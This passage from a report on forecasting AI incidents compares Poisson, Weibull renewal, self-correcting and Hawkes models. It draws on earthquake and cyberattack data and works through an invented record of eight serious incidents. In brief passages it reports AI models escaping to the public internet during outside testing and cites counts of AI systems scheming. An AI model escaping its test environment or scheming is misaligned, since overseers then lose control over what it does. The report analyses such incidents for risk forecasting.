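where s is the scale and k the shape. Integrating the hazard from 0 to t gives (t/s)^k, so the chance that a gap lasts longer than t is exp(−(t/s)^k). At t = s this is exp(−1), which means that 63% of gaps are shorter than s whatever the shape.

If k equals 1, the power is zero and the hazard stays at 1/s. If k is above 1, the hazard is zero right after an event and then rises. When k is 2, it rises in direct proportion to the elapsed time. If k is below 1, the hazard starts very high and falls. The table gives the hazard in incidents per year for three values of k, all with an average gap of three months.

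| Time since the last incident | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 month | 4.9 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 4 | 12.6 |

People who feel safe after a long quiet spell implicitly assume a shape below 1, while people who feel that an incident is overdue assume a shape above 1. Pooling developers with different constant rates also produces a falling hazard, as it did for the aircraft in Proschan's study, so an estimated shape below 1 doesn't prove that incidents affect each other.

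The assumption that every incident returns the system to the same state is hard to defend for AI, because the models in use often change between incidents. It is also unclear whose hazard an incident resets. If a company tightens its controls after an incident and its competitors do nothing, only that company's hazard falls. The combined stream of incidents from many such companies would look close to Poisson even if each company's hazard rose steeply between incidents. A forecaster therefore has to look for a rising hazard in the records of individual companies, which contain fewer incidents than the combined record.

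### Overdue earthquakes

The best-known use of a rising hazard is in forecasting large earthquakes on a single fault. Tectonic plates move at a nearly steady speed and strain the rock where they are locked together. A large earthquake releases much of that strain, which takes decades or centuries to build up again. If this account, known as elastic rebound, is complete, the hazard is low just after a large earthquake and grows with time. Official forecasts for California have combined renewal models of this kind with constant-rate models.

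Seismologists still disagree about how well elastic rebound works for forecasting. Near Parkfield in California, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 occurred in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, with an average gap of 22 years. In 1985 seismologists gave the next one a 95% chance of happening before 1993. It happened in 2004, after a gap of 38 years. A Weibull distribution with the same mean and spread as the five earlier gaps (shape about 3.3) gives a gap at least that long a probability of about 1%, compared with 17% for a constant rate with the same mean. One late earthquake does not refute elastic rebound, but the seismologists had picked Parkfield partly because its record looked so regular, and among many faults a few will look regular by chance.

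In 1991, Yan Kagan and David Jackson carried out a broader test, using a 1979 map that rated zones around the Pacific as more dangerous if they had gone a long time without a large earthquake. More than 40 large earthquakes had occurred since the map was made, and they had been more common in zones with recent activity, the opposite of what the map implied. Defenders of the map replied that the theory behind it applied only to the very largest earthquakes, which rupture a whole section of a plate boundary, and that the test had included smaller ones.

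Quiet periods may still be informative. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) mention in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* that having fewer earthquakes in a region than an aftershock model predicts may be a sign that a large one is coming. The forecaster compares the quiet with what she expected after the recent earthquakes, so this is a different claim from "it has been a long time".

The dispute continues even though geologists can measure how fast the plates move and have centuries of records for some faults. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI incidents.

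### Self-correcting processes

In a renewal process only the last event matters. If two earthquakes struck the same fault within a week, the hazard would afterwards be the same as if only the second had happened, although two earthquakes release more strain than one. A self-correcting process keeps track of the total. A standard form is

λ(t) = exp(a + bt − cN(t))

where N(t) is the number of events so far. The expression in brackets acts as the pressure. It rises by b every year and drops by c with every event. If the process is to remain stable, the drops must balance the rise in the long run, so the average number of events per year is b/c.

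With b = 2 and c = 0.5, that average is four a year. Each incident multiplies the rate by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and three months without an incident restore it. Two incidents in the same week cut the rate to 37% of its earlier level, and recovery takes six months without another. Because extra incidents now lead to fewer later, counts over long periods vary less than under a Poisson process with the same average.

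Laub and colleagues describe another model in which events suppress later events. In their example, the background rate is 0.5 per unit of time, and each event subtracts an amount that starts at 1 and fades exponentially. The rate cannot fall below zero. After an isolated event, another is impossible for about a third of a time unit, and then the rate climbs back towards 0.5. It never exceeds 0.5, whereas the rate in the pressure model keeps growing until an event occurs.

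### What would have to build up between AI incidents

The usual argument for modelling AI incidents as a self-correcting process is that an incident brings patches, pauses and attention, which lower the hazard until they fade. Abraham and colleagues report that Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The cars cannot crash while they are off the road, but the hazard rises again when testing resumes and managers turn to other problems.

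This argument supports a dip in the hazard after an incident, but it doesn't show that incidents become overdue. A patch that keeps working lowers the hazard permanently, as in the Goel–Okumoto model. If the response is extra vigilance, the hazard returns to its old level as the vigilance wears off, as in Laub and colleagues' example. In both cases, an incident is no more likely after a long quiet spell than it was before the last incident. Incidents become overdue only if something that raises the hazard accumulates between them. Suppose a company reviews what its agents may access only after an incident, while its staff grant the agents new permissions every month. The hazard then grows until the next incident prompts a review that reduces it. Anyone who calls an AI incident overdue should be able to name what has been building up, and preferably measure it.

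The permissions might instead grow at the same pace, with reviews every January, whether or not incidents happen. The hazard would still rise and fall, but it would depend on the date and not on past incidents, so a Poisson process with a changing rate would describe it.

Abraham and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in AIID's vehicle incidents. They compared incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions and three company decisions. None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The directions of the changes did not match expectations either. Incidents fell after three of the eight events expected to reduce them and rose after four. They rose after three of the nine events expected to increase them and fell after four.

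They suggest that companies respond so quickly that the six months after a crash contain both the shock and the response. That may be right, but the data can't separate the two effects, because the Tempe crash and Uber's suspension happened in the same month and so have the same before-and-after comparison, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. The number of incidents is also small. At 0.59 incidents a month, six months contain between three and four on average, so even halving the hazard would remove only about two.

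### Hawkes processes

The Hawkes process is the standard self-exciting model. Its rate is a background rate plus a fading contribution from every past event:

λ(t) = ν + Σ α × exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here ν (nu) is the background rate, the sum runs over all past event times tᵢ, α is the jump in the rate right after an event, and β determines how quickly that jump fades. Unlike in a renewal process, the contributions of past events add up, so three incidents in a week raise the rate more than one incident does.

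The key quantity is the branching ratio η (eta), the average number of events that one event directly triggers. It is the total of one event's contribution over all later time:

η = ∫ α × exp(−βu) du = α/β

The number of events that each event directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean η. Those events can trigger more, so a background event leads on average to η events in the first generation, η² in the second, and so on. If η is below 1, the average cluster, including the background event, has 1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η) events.

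The long-run rate r follows from the same reasoning. Every event is either a background event or the direct result of an earlier one. Background events arrive at rate ν, and triggered events at rate ηr, since r events a year each trigger η more on average. Therefore r = ν + ηr, which gives

r = ν / (1 − η)

If η is 1 or more, no stable rate exists and the expected number of events per year grows without limit.

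Suppose ν is two incidents a year, α is 13 a year and β is 26 a year. The branching ratio is 0.5, the long-run rate is four incidents a year, and a triggered incident comes on average two weeks after the one that triggered it. A constant-rate Poisson process with four incidents a year has the same long-run average, so a forecaster cannot tell from that average alone whether half of all incidents are triggered or none are.

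### One cluster, step by step

With these values, the rate after a long quiet spell is two incidents a year. If incident A happens on day 0, the rate jumps to 15 a year. By day 10, A's contribution has fallen from 13 to 6.4, and the total rate is 8.4. If a second incident, B, happens that day, the rate jumps to 21.4. By day 24, A contributes 2.4 and B contributes 4.8, so the total is 9.1. A third incident, C, on day 24 raises it to 22.1. If there are no more incidents, the rate falls to 2.3 by day 84.

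Each source's share of the rate just before an incident also gives the probability that the incident came from that source. Just before B, the background contributed 2 of the total rate of 8.4, so there is a 24% chance that B would have happened without A and a 76% chance that A triggered it. For C, the probabilities are 22% for the background, 26% for A and 52% for B. Seismologists use this calculation to separate main shocks from aftershocks. Dates alone can't establish whether one particular incident triggered another, and for AI incidents, an investigation of what happened would be far better evidence.

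Even in this model, a background incident has a 61% chance, exp(−0.5), of triggering no others and so forming a cluster of one. Another 18% of clusters contain two incidents, 8% contain three and 13% contain four or more. Several incidents that triggered no others are therefore only weak evidence against a branching ratio of 0.5.

The exponential fade is used mainly for convenience, because it lets the forecaster update the rate from its current value without going back through all earlier events. Aftershocks fade more slowly, roughly as a power of the elapsed time, and can continue for ten years or more after a large earthquake, according to a review quoted by Laub and colleagues. Large earthquakes also trigger more aftershocks than small ones. Both features could matter for AI, since a method of attack might stay in use for years against organisations that never install the patch, and a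 famous incident might inspire more imitators than an obscure one.

A model of violence in a psychiatric hospital shows how to include publicity. Staff sound an alarm after especially violent incidents, and people hear it throughout the building. Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, let an incident with an alarm affect other wards differently from an incident without one, and their model predicted later incidents better than the alternatives they tried. Because the alarm follows the worst incidents, its apparent effect could come partly from their severity, so they looked at other wards, where most people would have heard the alarm without seeing the violence. News coverage of AI incidents raises the same difficulty, because serious incidents get more coverage.

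### Why AI incidents might cluster

Imitation is the clearest way one AI incident could cause another. Attackers who read how someone made an agent leak data can try the same thing elsewhere. An attacker can also reuse a flaw until the developer fixes it. A well-documented case from ordinary software is Log4j, a widely used piece of code in which researchers found a serious flaw in 2021. Hackmageddon, a public list of cyberattacks, links 30 attacks to the flaw. Fourteen of them each hit multiple organisations, and those fourteen were spread over more than six months.

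Incidents can also cluster because they share an underlying fault, even when one incident doesn't cause the next. Companies that run the same AI model share its faults, and if a contractor tests models from several developers in the same badly isolated environment, each of those models could escape. Outside testers are a realistic source of incidents, since OpenAI's models reached the public internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Irregular.

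The distinction affects what a forecaster should expect from a successful intervention. Preventing an incident that others would have imitated also prevents the imitations. But when a faulty test environment causes repeated escapes, preventing one doesn't prevent the others unless someone repairs the environment. An early escape might even reduce later ones by exposing the fault.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) proposes Cox processes for common causes and Hawkes processes for feedback from one incident to the next. A Cox process is a Poisson process whose changing rate is itself random. Both models produce autocorrelation, meaning that busy periods tend to follow busy periods, so a forecaster can't conclude from autocorrelation in a record of AI incidents that incidents trigger one another.

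### Searches that uncover older incidents

Incidents may also cluster in the record because one disclosure prompts people to look for more. After a company discloses an incident, it may search its logs for others, journalists may ask its competitors about similar ones, and database editors may go back through old coverage.

Dating events by occurrence rather than disclosure only partly solves this. Suppose incidents happen at a steady two a month and a quarter of them normally become public. In August, a company reviews its logs for April to July and discloses enough cases to raise the public share for those months to three quarters. The record will average 0.5 incidents a month up to March, 1.5 from April to July, and 0.5 afterwards. All the dates are correct and the true rate never changed, but fitting a Hawkes model to this record could easily give the false result that earlier incidents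 triggered later ones.

The order of events helps separate the two explanations, because an incident can trigger only later incidents, while a search can also find earlier ones. Most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's page happened in May or June 2026, before the July attack that led the company to publish them, so that attack cannot have triggered them. Cases after July are harder to interpret because staff were also watching more closely by then.

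Databases can distort the record in the other direction too. Mengesha and colleagues note that AIID sometimes records a cluster of incidents as a single entry, which hides any triggering within the cluster.

### Contagion and common causes in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide much more data for separating triggering from common causes. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, fitted Hawkes models to the 2,528 attacks that Hackmageddon lists for 2021, taking into account attacks since 2018. In one version, the rate of attacks depended only on a background rate and earlier attacks. In the others, it also rose for a time after a software flaw was published. They tried three lists of flaws, each broader than the last.

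| Flaws included in the model | Number published in 2021 | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 |
| Flaws that Hackmageddon links to an attack | 128 | 0.58 |
| Flaws known to have been exploited | 175 | 0.56 |
| All flaws in the US national database with a severity score above 5 out of 10 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

The first three branching ratios are too close to tell apart given their uncertainty, but the last is clearly lower. In the simplest model, earlier attacks triggered 61% of attacks and the background accounted for the rest. In the model with the longest list, about 36% came from earlier attacks, 29% from newly published flaws and 35% from the background. Boumezoued and colleagues conclude that a standard Hawkes model overstates contagion because it attributes all clustering to earlier attacks.

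A simulation in the same paper shows how large the error can be. It produced three days of artificial attacks with a true branching ratio of 0.71 and frequent external shocks. A model that included the shocks estimated the ratio at 0.69, but a model without them estimated it at 1.04, which would mean that attacks were multiplying without limit.

The 0.36 could be wrong. With nearly 49 flaws published a day, each one adds very little to the rate, and the model mostly picks up whether a day had many or few publications. If flaw publications and attack reports both slow at weekends, they would rise and fall together even if neither affected the other. In a test of fit, the model with the longest list did best, with a p-value of 0.17. The models with the two shorter lists had p-values of 0.048 and 0.051, on either side of the conventional limit of 0.05.

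The estimated effects are also very brief. In the model without external shocks, half of an attack's influence is gone after about 11 hours and 95% after two days. Hackmageddon gives the day of an attack but not the hour, so its dates are barely precise enough to resolve most of the estimated contagion. The exploitation of Log4j over half a year doesn't fit such a fast decay, and a model of this kind would have to count most of those attacks as background.

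Boumezoued and colleagues also point to a correlation of 0.91 between the number of attacks in one month and the next, but this is weak evidence of contagion. The yearly total doubled from 1,310 in 2018 to 2,649 in 2022, and a Poisson process with those yearly rates and no triggering would give a correlation of about 0.9.

The choice of model affects a forecast's spread more than its average. All four fits imply a long-run average of about 6.9 or 7.0 attacks a day, or roughly 2,530 a year, compared with 2,649 in 2022. If attacks were Poisson, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of about 50, and the 2022 count would be more than two standard deviations above the average. A branching ratio of 0.36 raises the standard deviation to about 80, and 0.61 raises it to about 130, which would make a gap of that size unremarkable.

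The second phase in the paper's title is the response, which begins on a chosen day. From then on, newly published flaws stop adding to the attack rate, the background rate falls, the after-effects of earlier attacks shrink and later attacks become less contagious. In one simulated run, three attacks followed the start of the response, compared with 14 without it. Boumezoued and colleagues had no data to estimate the effect of a response, so they assumed its size. In their scenarios, lowering the background rate helped much more than weakening the after-effects of earlier attacks, as one would expect if those effects disappear within two days.

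A model in which triggering is followed by correction may suit AI better than a model with only one of them. An incident could attract imitators for a few weeks until the developer fixes the flaw, after which the hazard might stay below its old level for months. Laub and colleagues describe a related model, the renewal Hawkes process, in which background events follow a renewal process and each event can still trigger others. The drawback of such models is that they have more parameters to estimate.

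### Triggering that disappears in coarser data

Forecasters need sufficiently precise dates to detect triggering. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) warns that grouping events into periods that are too long can hide it. If one incident triggers another three days later, monthly data will usually count both in the same month without recording their order.

*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* illustrates the problem on a scale of minutes, using 251 million intrusion alerts from a US university network. In a random 1% sample of the alerts, a Hawkes process fitted better than either a constant-rate or a changing-rate Poisson process. In the full data, however, the estimated triggering was much weaker, and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process with a slowly varying rate. When the researchers then grouped the alerts into periods of one to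 15 minutes, triggering was strongest at one or two minutes and faded quickly as the periods grew, until the Hawkes and changing-rate models behaved almost alike.

The first result is odd because discarding 99 out of 100 alerts at random removes the trigger of nearly every triggered alert that remains, which should have made triggering harder to detect in the sample than in the full data. Perhaps the Hawkes process fitted the sample well because it mimicked slow changes in the rate, such as the difference between day and night. The second result is easier to interpret and agrees with the warning about long periods.

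Researchers can fit a Hawkes process without exact event times. Brisley and colleagues used a version that works with fixed intervals, because hospital staff had rounded most times to the nearest five minutes. Laub and colleagues explain how to estimate the background rate, the jump and the speed of decay from the mean and variance of the event counts and from how strongly counts at different times vary together. Both methods require intervals that are short compared with the time over which one event affects the next.

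### The lack of fits to AI incidents

No published study appears to have fitted a renewal, self-correcting or Hawkes model to the dates of AI incidents. The closest evidence is the monthly vehicle counts that Abraham and colleagues analysed for other purposes. The variance of those counts was 1.2 times their mean, and a negative binomial model fitted them hardly better than a Poisson model. In the Hawkes example with a branching ratio of 0.5 and an average delay of two weeks, the variance of monthly counts would be about 2.2 times the mean. With the same delay, a branching ratio of about 0.15 could produce the observed ratio of 1.2, but chance alone could also produce it.

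They also fitted a time-series model that adjusts its forecast after each month according to how far the actual count differed from the expected one. A month with three more incidents than expected raised the next month's forecast by only about 0.14. Neither result suggests that one vehicle incident sets off many others in the following weeks.

This evidence covers only incidents that AIID lists separately. Imitation is also unlikely among vehicle incidents, because one car crash doesn't prompt someone to cause another. It is more likely among agent intrusions and fraud. The deepfake counts varied more than a Poisson model predicts, but that alone doesn't show that one deepfake inspired another.

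Forecasters cannot fit a Hawkes process to the agent intrusions of 2026, because only two of the five or six known events above the unauthorised-access threshold can be dated to the day. A model in which an incident at any of five developers could trigger more incidents at any of the five would need 25 branching ratios. Forecasters who want to use a Hawkes process therefore have to assume a branching ratio and a speed of decay. The cyberattack estimates of 0.36 to 0.61 are a poor substitute, because they describe effects that mostly vanish within two days, while imitation of an AI incident might take weeks.

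## How the forecasts differ on the same record

Nobody can yet fit all of these models to serious AI incidents, but an invented record can show how much their forecasts differ. Suppose eight serious incidents happened in 24 months, the last at the end of month 24. The severity threshold is again an AI agent destroying data or halting a service at an organisation other than its operator. A forecaster estimates the chance of at least one more such incident in the next three months, first after one month without an incident and again after nine, if none has happened by then.

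She compares five models, all based on an average of four incidents a year. Two have a constant rate, which is known in one and estimated from the record in the other, using the prior a = 0.5 and b = 0. Two are renewal processes with Weibull gaps that average three months, one with a rising hazard (k = 2) and one with a falling hazard (k = 0.6). The last is a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.5 and a decay rate of 1 per month, so a triggered incident comes on average a month after the one that triggered it. She assumes the Weibull shapes, the branching ratio and the decay rate because eight events are too few to estimate them.

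| Model | Chance of an incident within three months, after one quiet month | The same, after nine quiet months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, known | 63% | 63% |
| Constant rate, estimated | 62% | 52% |
| Weibull gaps, k = 2 | 73% | Over 99% |
| Weibull gaps, k = 0.6 | 58% | 37% |
| Hawkes process | 49% | 39% |

Each entry is one minus the chance that the next three months are quiet. For the known rate, this is 1 − exp(−1). For the estimated rate, it is 1 − (25/28)^8.5 after one quiet month and 1 − (33/36)^8.5 after nine. With k = 2, the scale s is 3.39 months, and the entries are 1 − exp(−(4² − 1²)/s²) after one quiet month and 1 − exp(−(12² − 9²)/s²) after nine. With k = 0.6, s is 1.99 months, and each square in these formulas becomes a power of 0.6.

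In the Hawkes process, the background rate contributes 0.5 expected incidents over three months. The last incident adds 0.5 × exp(−1) × (1 − exp(−3)), or 0.17, after one quiet month and almost nothing after nine. The first entry is therefore 1 − exp(−0.67), or 49%. This leaves out the seven earlier incidents, whose dates aren't in the record. If one of them happened a month before the last, the forecast would rise to 52%. If the last three all happened at the end of month 24, it would rise to 64%.

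### Two surprising entries

A month after an incident, the Hawkes process, in which incidents trigger one another, gives the lowest chance of at least one incident in the next three months. Its rate at that moment is 4.2 incidents a year, slightly above the long-run average, and the expected number of incidents over the three months is 1.03, compared with 1 for the constant rate. The chance is lower because the counts are overdispersed, with more three-month periods that have several incidents and more that have none. A forecaster who reports only the chance of at least one incident would miss this difference.

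The entry of over 99% is less reliable than it looks. With k = 2 and an average gap of exactly three months, the chance of nine quiet months after an incident is less than one in a thousand. If nine quiet months do happen, the most likely explanation is that the model has the wrong shape or the wrong average gap. If the forecaster treats the average gap as uncertain, as she did with the constant rate, and the earlier gaps varied as much as the model predicts, the forecast falls to about 93%. That is still far above the other forecasts, because the assumed shape makes the hazard rise throughout a quiet spell.

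### From one week to two years

The models differ most over very short periods. In the first week after an incident, the chance of another is 7% with the known constant rate, 13% in the Hawkes process, 24% with k = 0.6 and 0.5% with k = 2. All of them have the same long-run average, but someone deciding whether to keep an emergency team on duty that week would need to know which model is right.

Over two years, the time since the last incident makes little difference to the forecasts. A constant rate of four a year gives eight expected incidents. The Weibull and Hawkes models give between about 7.5 and 8.5, whether the two years start after one quiet month or after nine. The difference is small because the Weibull model, a renewal process, resets at the next incident, and the last incident's effect on the Hawkes model soon fades.

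A quiet spell affects the forecast from the estimated constant-rate model for longer, because the lower rate estimate applies to the whole two-year forecast. After nine quiet months, the model forecasts 6.2 incidents over the next two years, compared with 8.2 after one quiet month.

Growth, by contrast, has a small effect at first that then compounds. If the rate starts at four a year and doubles every year, the chance of an incident within three months is 66%, compared with 63% at a constant rate. Over two years, the expected number of incidents is 12/ln 2, or about 17, more than twice the 8 expected at a constant rate. The choice among the Weibull and Hawkes models changes the expected number by at most about half an incident.

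The forecast of 17 incidents assumes that growth begins only now. If incidents had already been doubling every year during the 24-month record, most of the eight incidents would probably have come late in it, and the current rate would be about 7.4 a year. The next two years would then bring about 32 incidents, and the chance of at least one in the next three months would be 87%. So growth can matter even for a short forecast if the forecaster estimates today's rate by averaging over a long record.

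Doubling every year is somewhat faster than the growth in all recorded AI incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives Stanford's count for 2023 as 149 incidents. The count rose to 362 in 2025, which is growth of about 56% a year, or a doubling every 19 months. If serious incidents grew this fast from a rate of four a year, there would be about 13 over two years.

A growth rate measured over a few months is even riskier to extend. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression to 152 days of reports of AI systems scheming and found growth of 47% a month, which would multiply the rate by about 100 in a year. Starting from four incidents a year, that growth would produce a total of about 9,000 incidents over two years, which is not credible. Even careful scenarios can differ widely. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025)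 projected the OECD monitor's counts to 2030 from data up to October 2024. Its average scenario has about 1,000 incidents a month, and its worst has more than 2,500.

For a three-month question, a forecaster should therefore focus on the dates of recent incidents and whether one could have triggered another. For a two-year question, it is more useful to study how fast use is growing and whether the danger per hour of use is falling.

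### How widely the counts vary

The expected number of incidents is also a poor guide to how many could occur in a bad year. The ratio of the variance to the mean is a simple measure of the spread, and it equals 1 for a Poisson process with a known constant rate.

*The Second Order Terms of the Variance Curves* (Hautphenne, Kerner and colleagues, 2013) explains that, for a renewal process, the variance-to-mean ratio of the count approaches the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps as the period gets longer. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For Weibull gaps, its square is 0.27 when k = 2 and 3.1 when k = 0.6. For a Hawkes process with branching ratio η, *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) derives a long-run ratio of 1/(1 − η)², which is 4 when η = 0.5.

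A single year is too short to reach these limits. In the Hawkes process, some clusters begin before the year or continue after it, so the year's count includes only part of them. The table gives approximate figures for a year chosen at random, except for the estimated rate, where it gives the forecast for the year after month 24.

| Model | Variance/mean, long run | Variance/mean, one year | Chance of no incidents in the year | Chance of ten or more |
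|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, known | 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.8% |
| Constant rate, estimated | Keeps growing | 1.5 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Weibull gaps, k = 2 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Almost none | Below 0.01% |
| Weibull gaps, k = 0.6 | 3.1 | About 2.5 | 15% | 6% |
| Hawkes process | 4 | 3.5 | 12% | 8–9% |

An insurer or response team that can handle nine incidents a year would be overwhelmed about once in 120 years if the rate were constant and known. The Hawkes process would overwhelm it about once in 12 years. It would also produce many more years with no incidents than a constant rate would, and after such years the team might look unnecessary. With k = 2, roughly four years in five would have three, four or five incidents.

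Even if incidents don't affect each other, uncertainty about a constant rate is enough to raise the chance of ten or more in a year from 0.8% to 3.5%. Growth can also raise that chance, to 7% if the rate doubled steadily from four a year over the coming year.

Even when incidents are rare, the distribution of the gaps between them can have a large effect on how much the counts vary. *Count Models Based on Weibull Interarrival Times* (Adrian, Bradlow and colleagues, 2013) compares count distributions that all have a mean of two events. The variance is 2 for a Poisson process, 0.88 for Weibull gaps with a shape parameter of 1.5, and 3.40 for Weibull gaps with a shape parameter of 0.5. The paper notes that a flexible model of the gaps can sometimes explain extra variation that analysts would otherwise attribute to differences between people. The corresponding mistake with AI incidents would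 be to conclude from highly variable counts that some developers are much more dangerous than others, when every developer has irregular gaps.

The ratio also depends on the length of the counting period. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data from a financial exchange, found a ratio of 52 in periods of a tenth of a second and about a thousand in periods of a minute. The Hawkes process in the example has a ratio of 1.6 in monthly counts and 3.5 in yearly ones. The ratio of 1.2 in the monthly vehicle counts therefore doesn't rule out a higher ratio in yearly counts.

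The spread also makes growth harder to recognise. If 17 incidents occurred in the next two years, a forecaster might conclude that the rate had doubled each year. With a known constant rate of four a year, 17 or more incidents would occur in only 0.4% of two-year periods. In the Hawkes process, that many would occur in about 7 or 8% of two-year periods, even without growth.

### Averaging the forecasts

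When the record is too short to choose a model, a forecaster can take a weighted average of the models' forecasts. *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)* (Field, Biasi and colleagues, 2015) describes how California's official earthquake forecast does this. It gives weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 to three renewal models, which differ in how regular they assume earthquakes to be, and the remaining 0.2 to a constant-rate model.

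These weights came from an informal poll at a review meeting. The constant rate was included partly because some participants considered elastic rebound unproven, and partly because the renewal models gave no chance of a large earthquake immediately after a bigger one and entirely within the same stretch of fault. The working group knew of no confirmed case of this but did not want to rule it out. The Weibull model with k = 2 needs a similar hedge for the first week after an AI incident, when it gives only a 0.5% chance of another.

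In the invented example, the forecaster can leave out the known-rate model, since she never knows the rate exactly, and weight the other four models at 25% each. The average forecast is 60% after one quiet month and 57% after nine. These averages are close partly by accident. After nine months, the forecasts from the falling-hazard and triggering models have dropped below 40%, but another model's forecast of over 99% pulls the average back up.

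She can instead use the quiet months to update the weights. In Bayesian model averaging, she multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Model | Chance of nine quiet months after the last incident | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, estimated | 6.7% | 25% | 23% |
| Weibull gaps, k = 2 | 0.09% | 25% | 0.3% |
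| Weibull gaps, k = 0.6 | 8.5% | 25% | 29% |
| Hawkes process | 13.5% | 25% | 47% |

The average forecast falls from 57% to 42%, almost entirely because the k = 2 model loses most of its weight. If the forecaster dropped that model and weighted the other three equally, she would get 43%. The period without incidents is strong evidence against a steeply rising hazard with a three-month average gap, but it only doubles the odds of the Hawkes process relative to the constant rate. A full calculation would also use the dates of the other seven incidents.

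The strength of the evidence against k = 2 depends on whether the average gap is uncertain or fixed. Nine quiet months are about 15 times less likely under k = 2 than under the estimated constant rate if the gap is uncertain, as in the version that gave 93%, and about 80 times less likely if it is fixed at three months. The forecaster should therefore allow for uncertain parameters within each model before she compares the models.

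*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) raises a more general objection to Bayesian model averaging, calling it flawed when the true process is not among the candidate models. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) notes that, with enough data, Bayesian model averaging puts all the weight on a single model, even if a mixture would forecast better. The real process behind AI incidents is unlikely to be exactly Weibull or exactly Hawkes. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on observations left out of the fitting. But stacking needs many observations to test against, so eight incidents would give very unstable weights.

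Equal weights are a reasonable default for such a short record. Researchers who combine forecasts have repeatedly found that optimised weights do no better than equal ones, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports one explanation, by Smith and Wallis, that when the best weights are close to equal, the error in estimating them can reduce accuracy more than the better weights would improve it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before a test can reliably distinguish their forecasts.

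*A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a compromise that Clemen and Winkler proposed in 1986. The forecaster estimates the weights from the data and then moves them closer to equal, with a larger adjustment when the evidence is weak. With weights halfway between the equal and the updated ones, the forecast after nine quiet months would be about 50%. The k = 2 model would still have 13% of the weight, which is hard to defend if the average gap really is three months. A better choice here is to cut that model's weight sharply and keep the other three about equal, which gives a forecast in the low forties.

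Averaging has a larger effect on the chance of a bad year. With the four models weighted equally, the chance of ten or more incidents is about 4.5%, over five times the chance under a known constant rate. About two percentage points of that come from the Hawkes process. A forecaster who thinks incidents are unlikely to trigger one another should still give that model some weight if a cluster of incidents would be very harmful.

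Averaging the forecasts can also hide how much they disagree. A constant rate gives 8 expected incidents over two years and yearly doubling gives 17, so weighting them equally gives 12 or 13. Someone planning for that number would have far too much capacity if the rate stayed constant and too little if it doubled each year, so the forecaster should report both forecasts as well as the average.

Field and colleagues report the lowest and highest probabilities across their 5,760 model versions because a 95% range would imply that they had included every viable model, and they know they had not. The forecaster with the invented record is in a worse position, because all of her models use the same eight incidents and would start from too low a rate if other incidents had gone unreported.

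## Testing which model fits

Averaging the models lets a forecaster postpone choosing between them. With enough dated incidents, she can instead test them against the record. She should look for a trend first, because a trend distorts most of the later tests.

The simplest check is to plot the cumulative number of incidents against the date. Under a constant rate, the line stays close to straight. It bends upwards if the rate grows and flattens if repairs are working. Clusters appear as steep stretches between flat ones. But a constant rate also produces some steep and flat stretches, and people easily read too much into them. A good safeguard is to plot 20 simulated records, each with the same number of incidents on random dates, and see whether the real one stands out.

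### The Laplace trend test

If the rate is constant, the n incidents in a record of length T fall on random dates, so their average date should be near the middle. The Laplace test measures how far the average is from T/2:

U = (average incident time − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the average of n random dates. Under a constant rate, U approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A positive U means incidents came late in the record. If the record stops at an incident, the forecaster uses that incident's date as T and leaves it out of the average.

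Suppose eight incidents in 24 months have an average date of month 15, three months after the midpoint. Then U is 3/2.45, or about 1.2, which is consistent with a constant rate. But if the rate doubled every year, the test would detect the trend in only about 18% of records with eight incidents. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 51 incidents in the same two years.

A cluster of incidents can look like growth. If four of the eight incidents were spread evenly over the two years and the other four came in the final week, U would be about 2.4 because of that one burst. Growing use of AI or better reporting would also raise U. Late reports lower it, because the newest incidents are missing from the data.

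### Counts and gaps

To test for clustering, the forecaster divides the record into m equal periods and computes the variance-to-mean ratio of the counts. Under a constant-rate Poisson process, the ratio is about 1, with a standard deviation of about √(2/(m − 1)). For 24 months the standard deviation is 0.29, so chance alone would rarely give a ratio above about 1.5. The Hawkes process in the invented example has a ratio of 1.6 in monthly counts, so this test would miss its clustering roughly half the time. For the 128 months of vehicle incidents, chance alone would give a ratio of 1.2 or more about 6% of the time.

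Growth can easily look like clustering in this test. Yearly counts of 2, 4, 8 and 16 have a variance-to-mean ratio of 5 even if no incident triggered another. The network alerts in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* averaged 4,309 a minute with a standard deviation of 2,766, which gives a ratio of almost 1,800, but the estimated triggering in the full data was weak. The forecaster should fit the trend first and then measure how much the counts vary around it.

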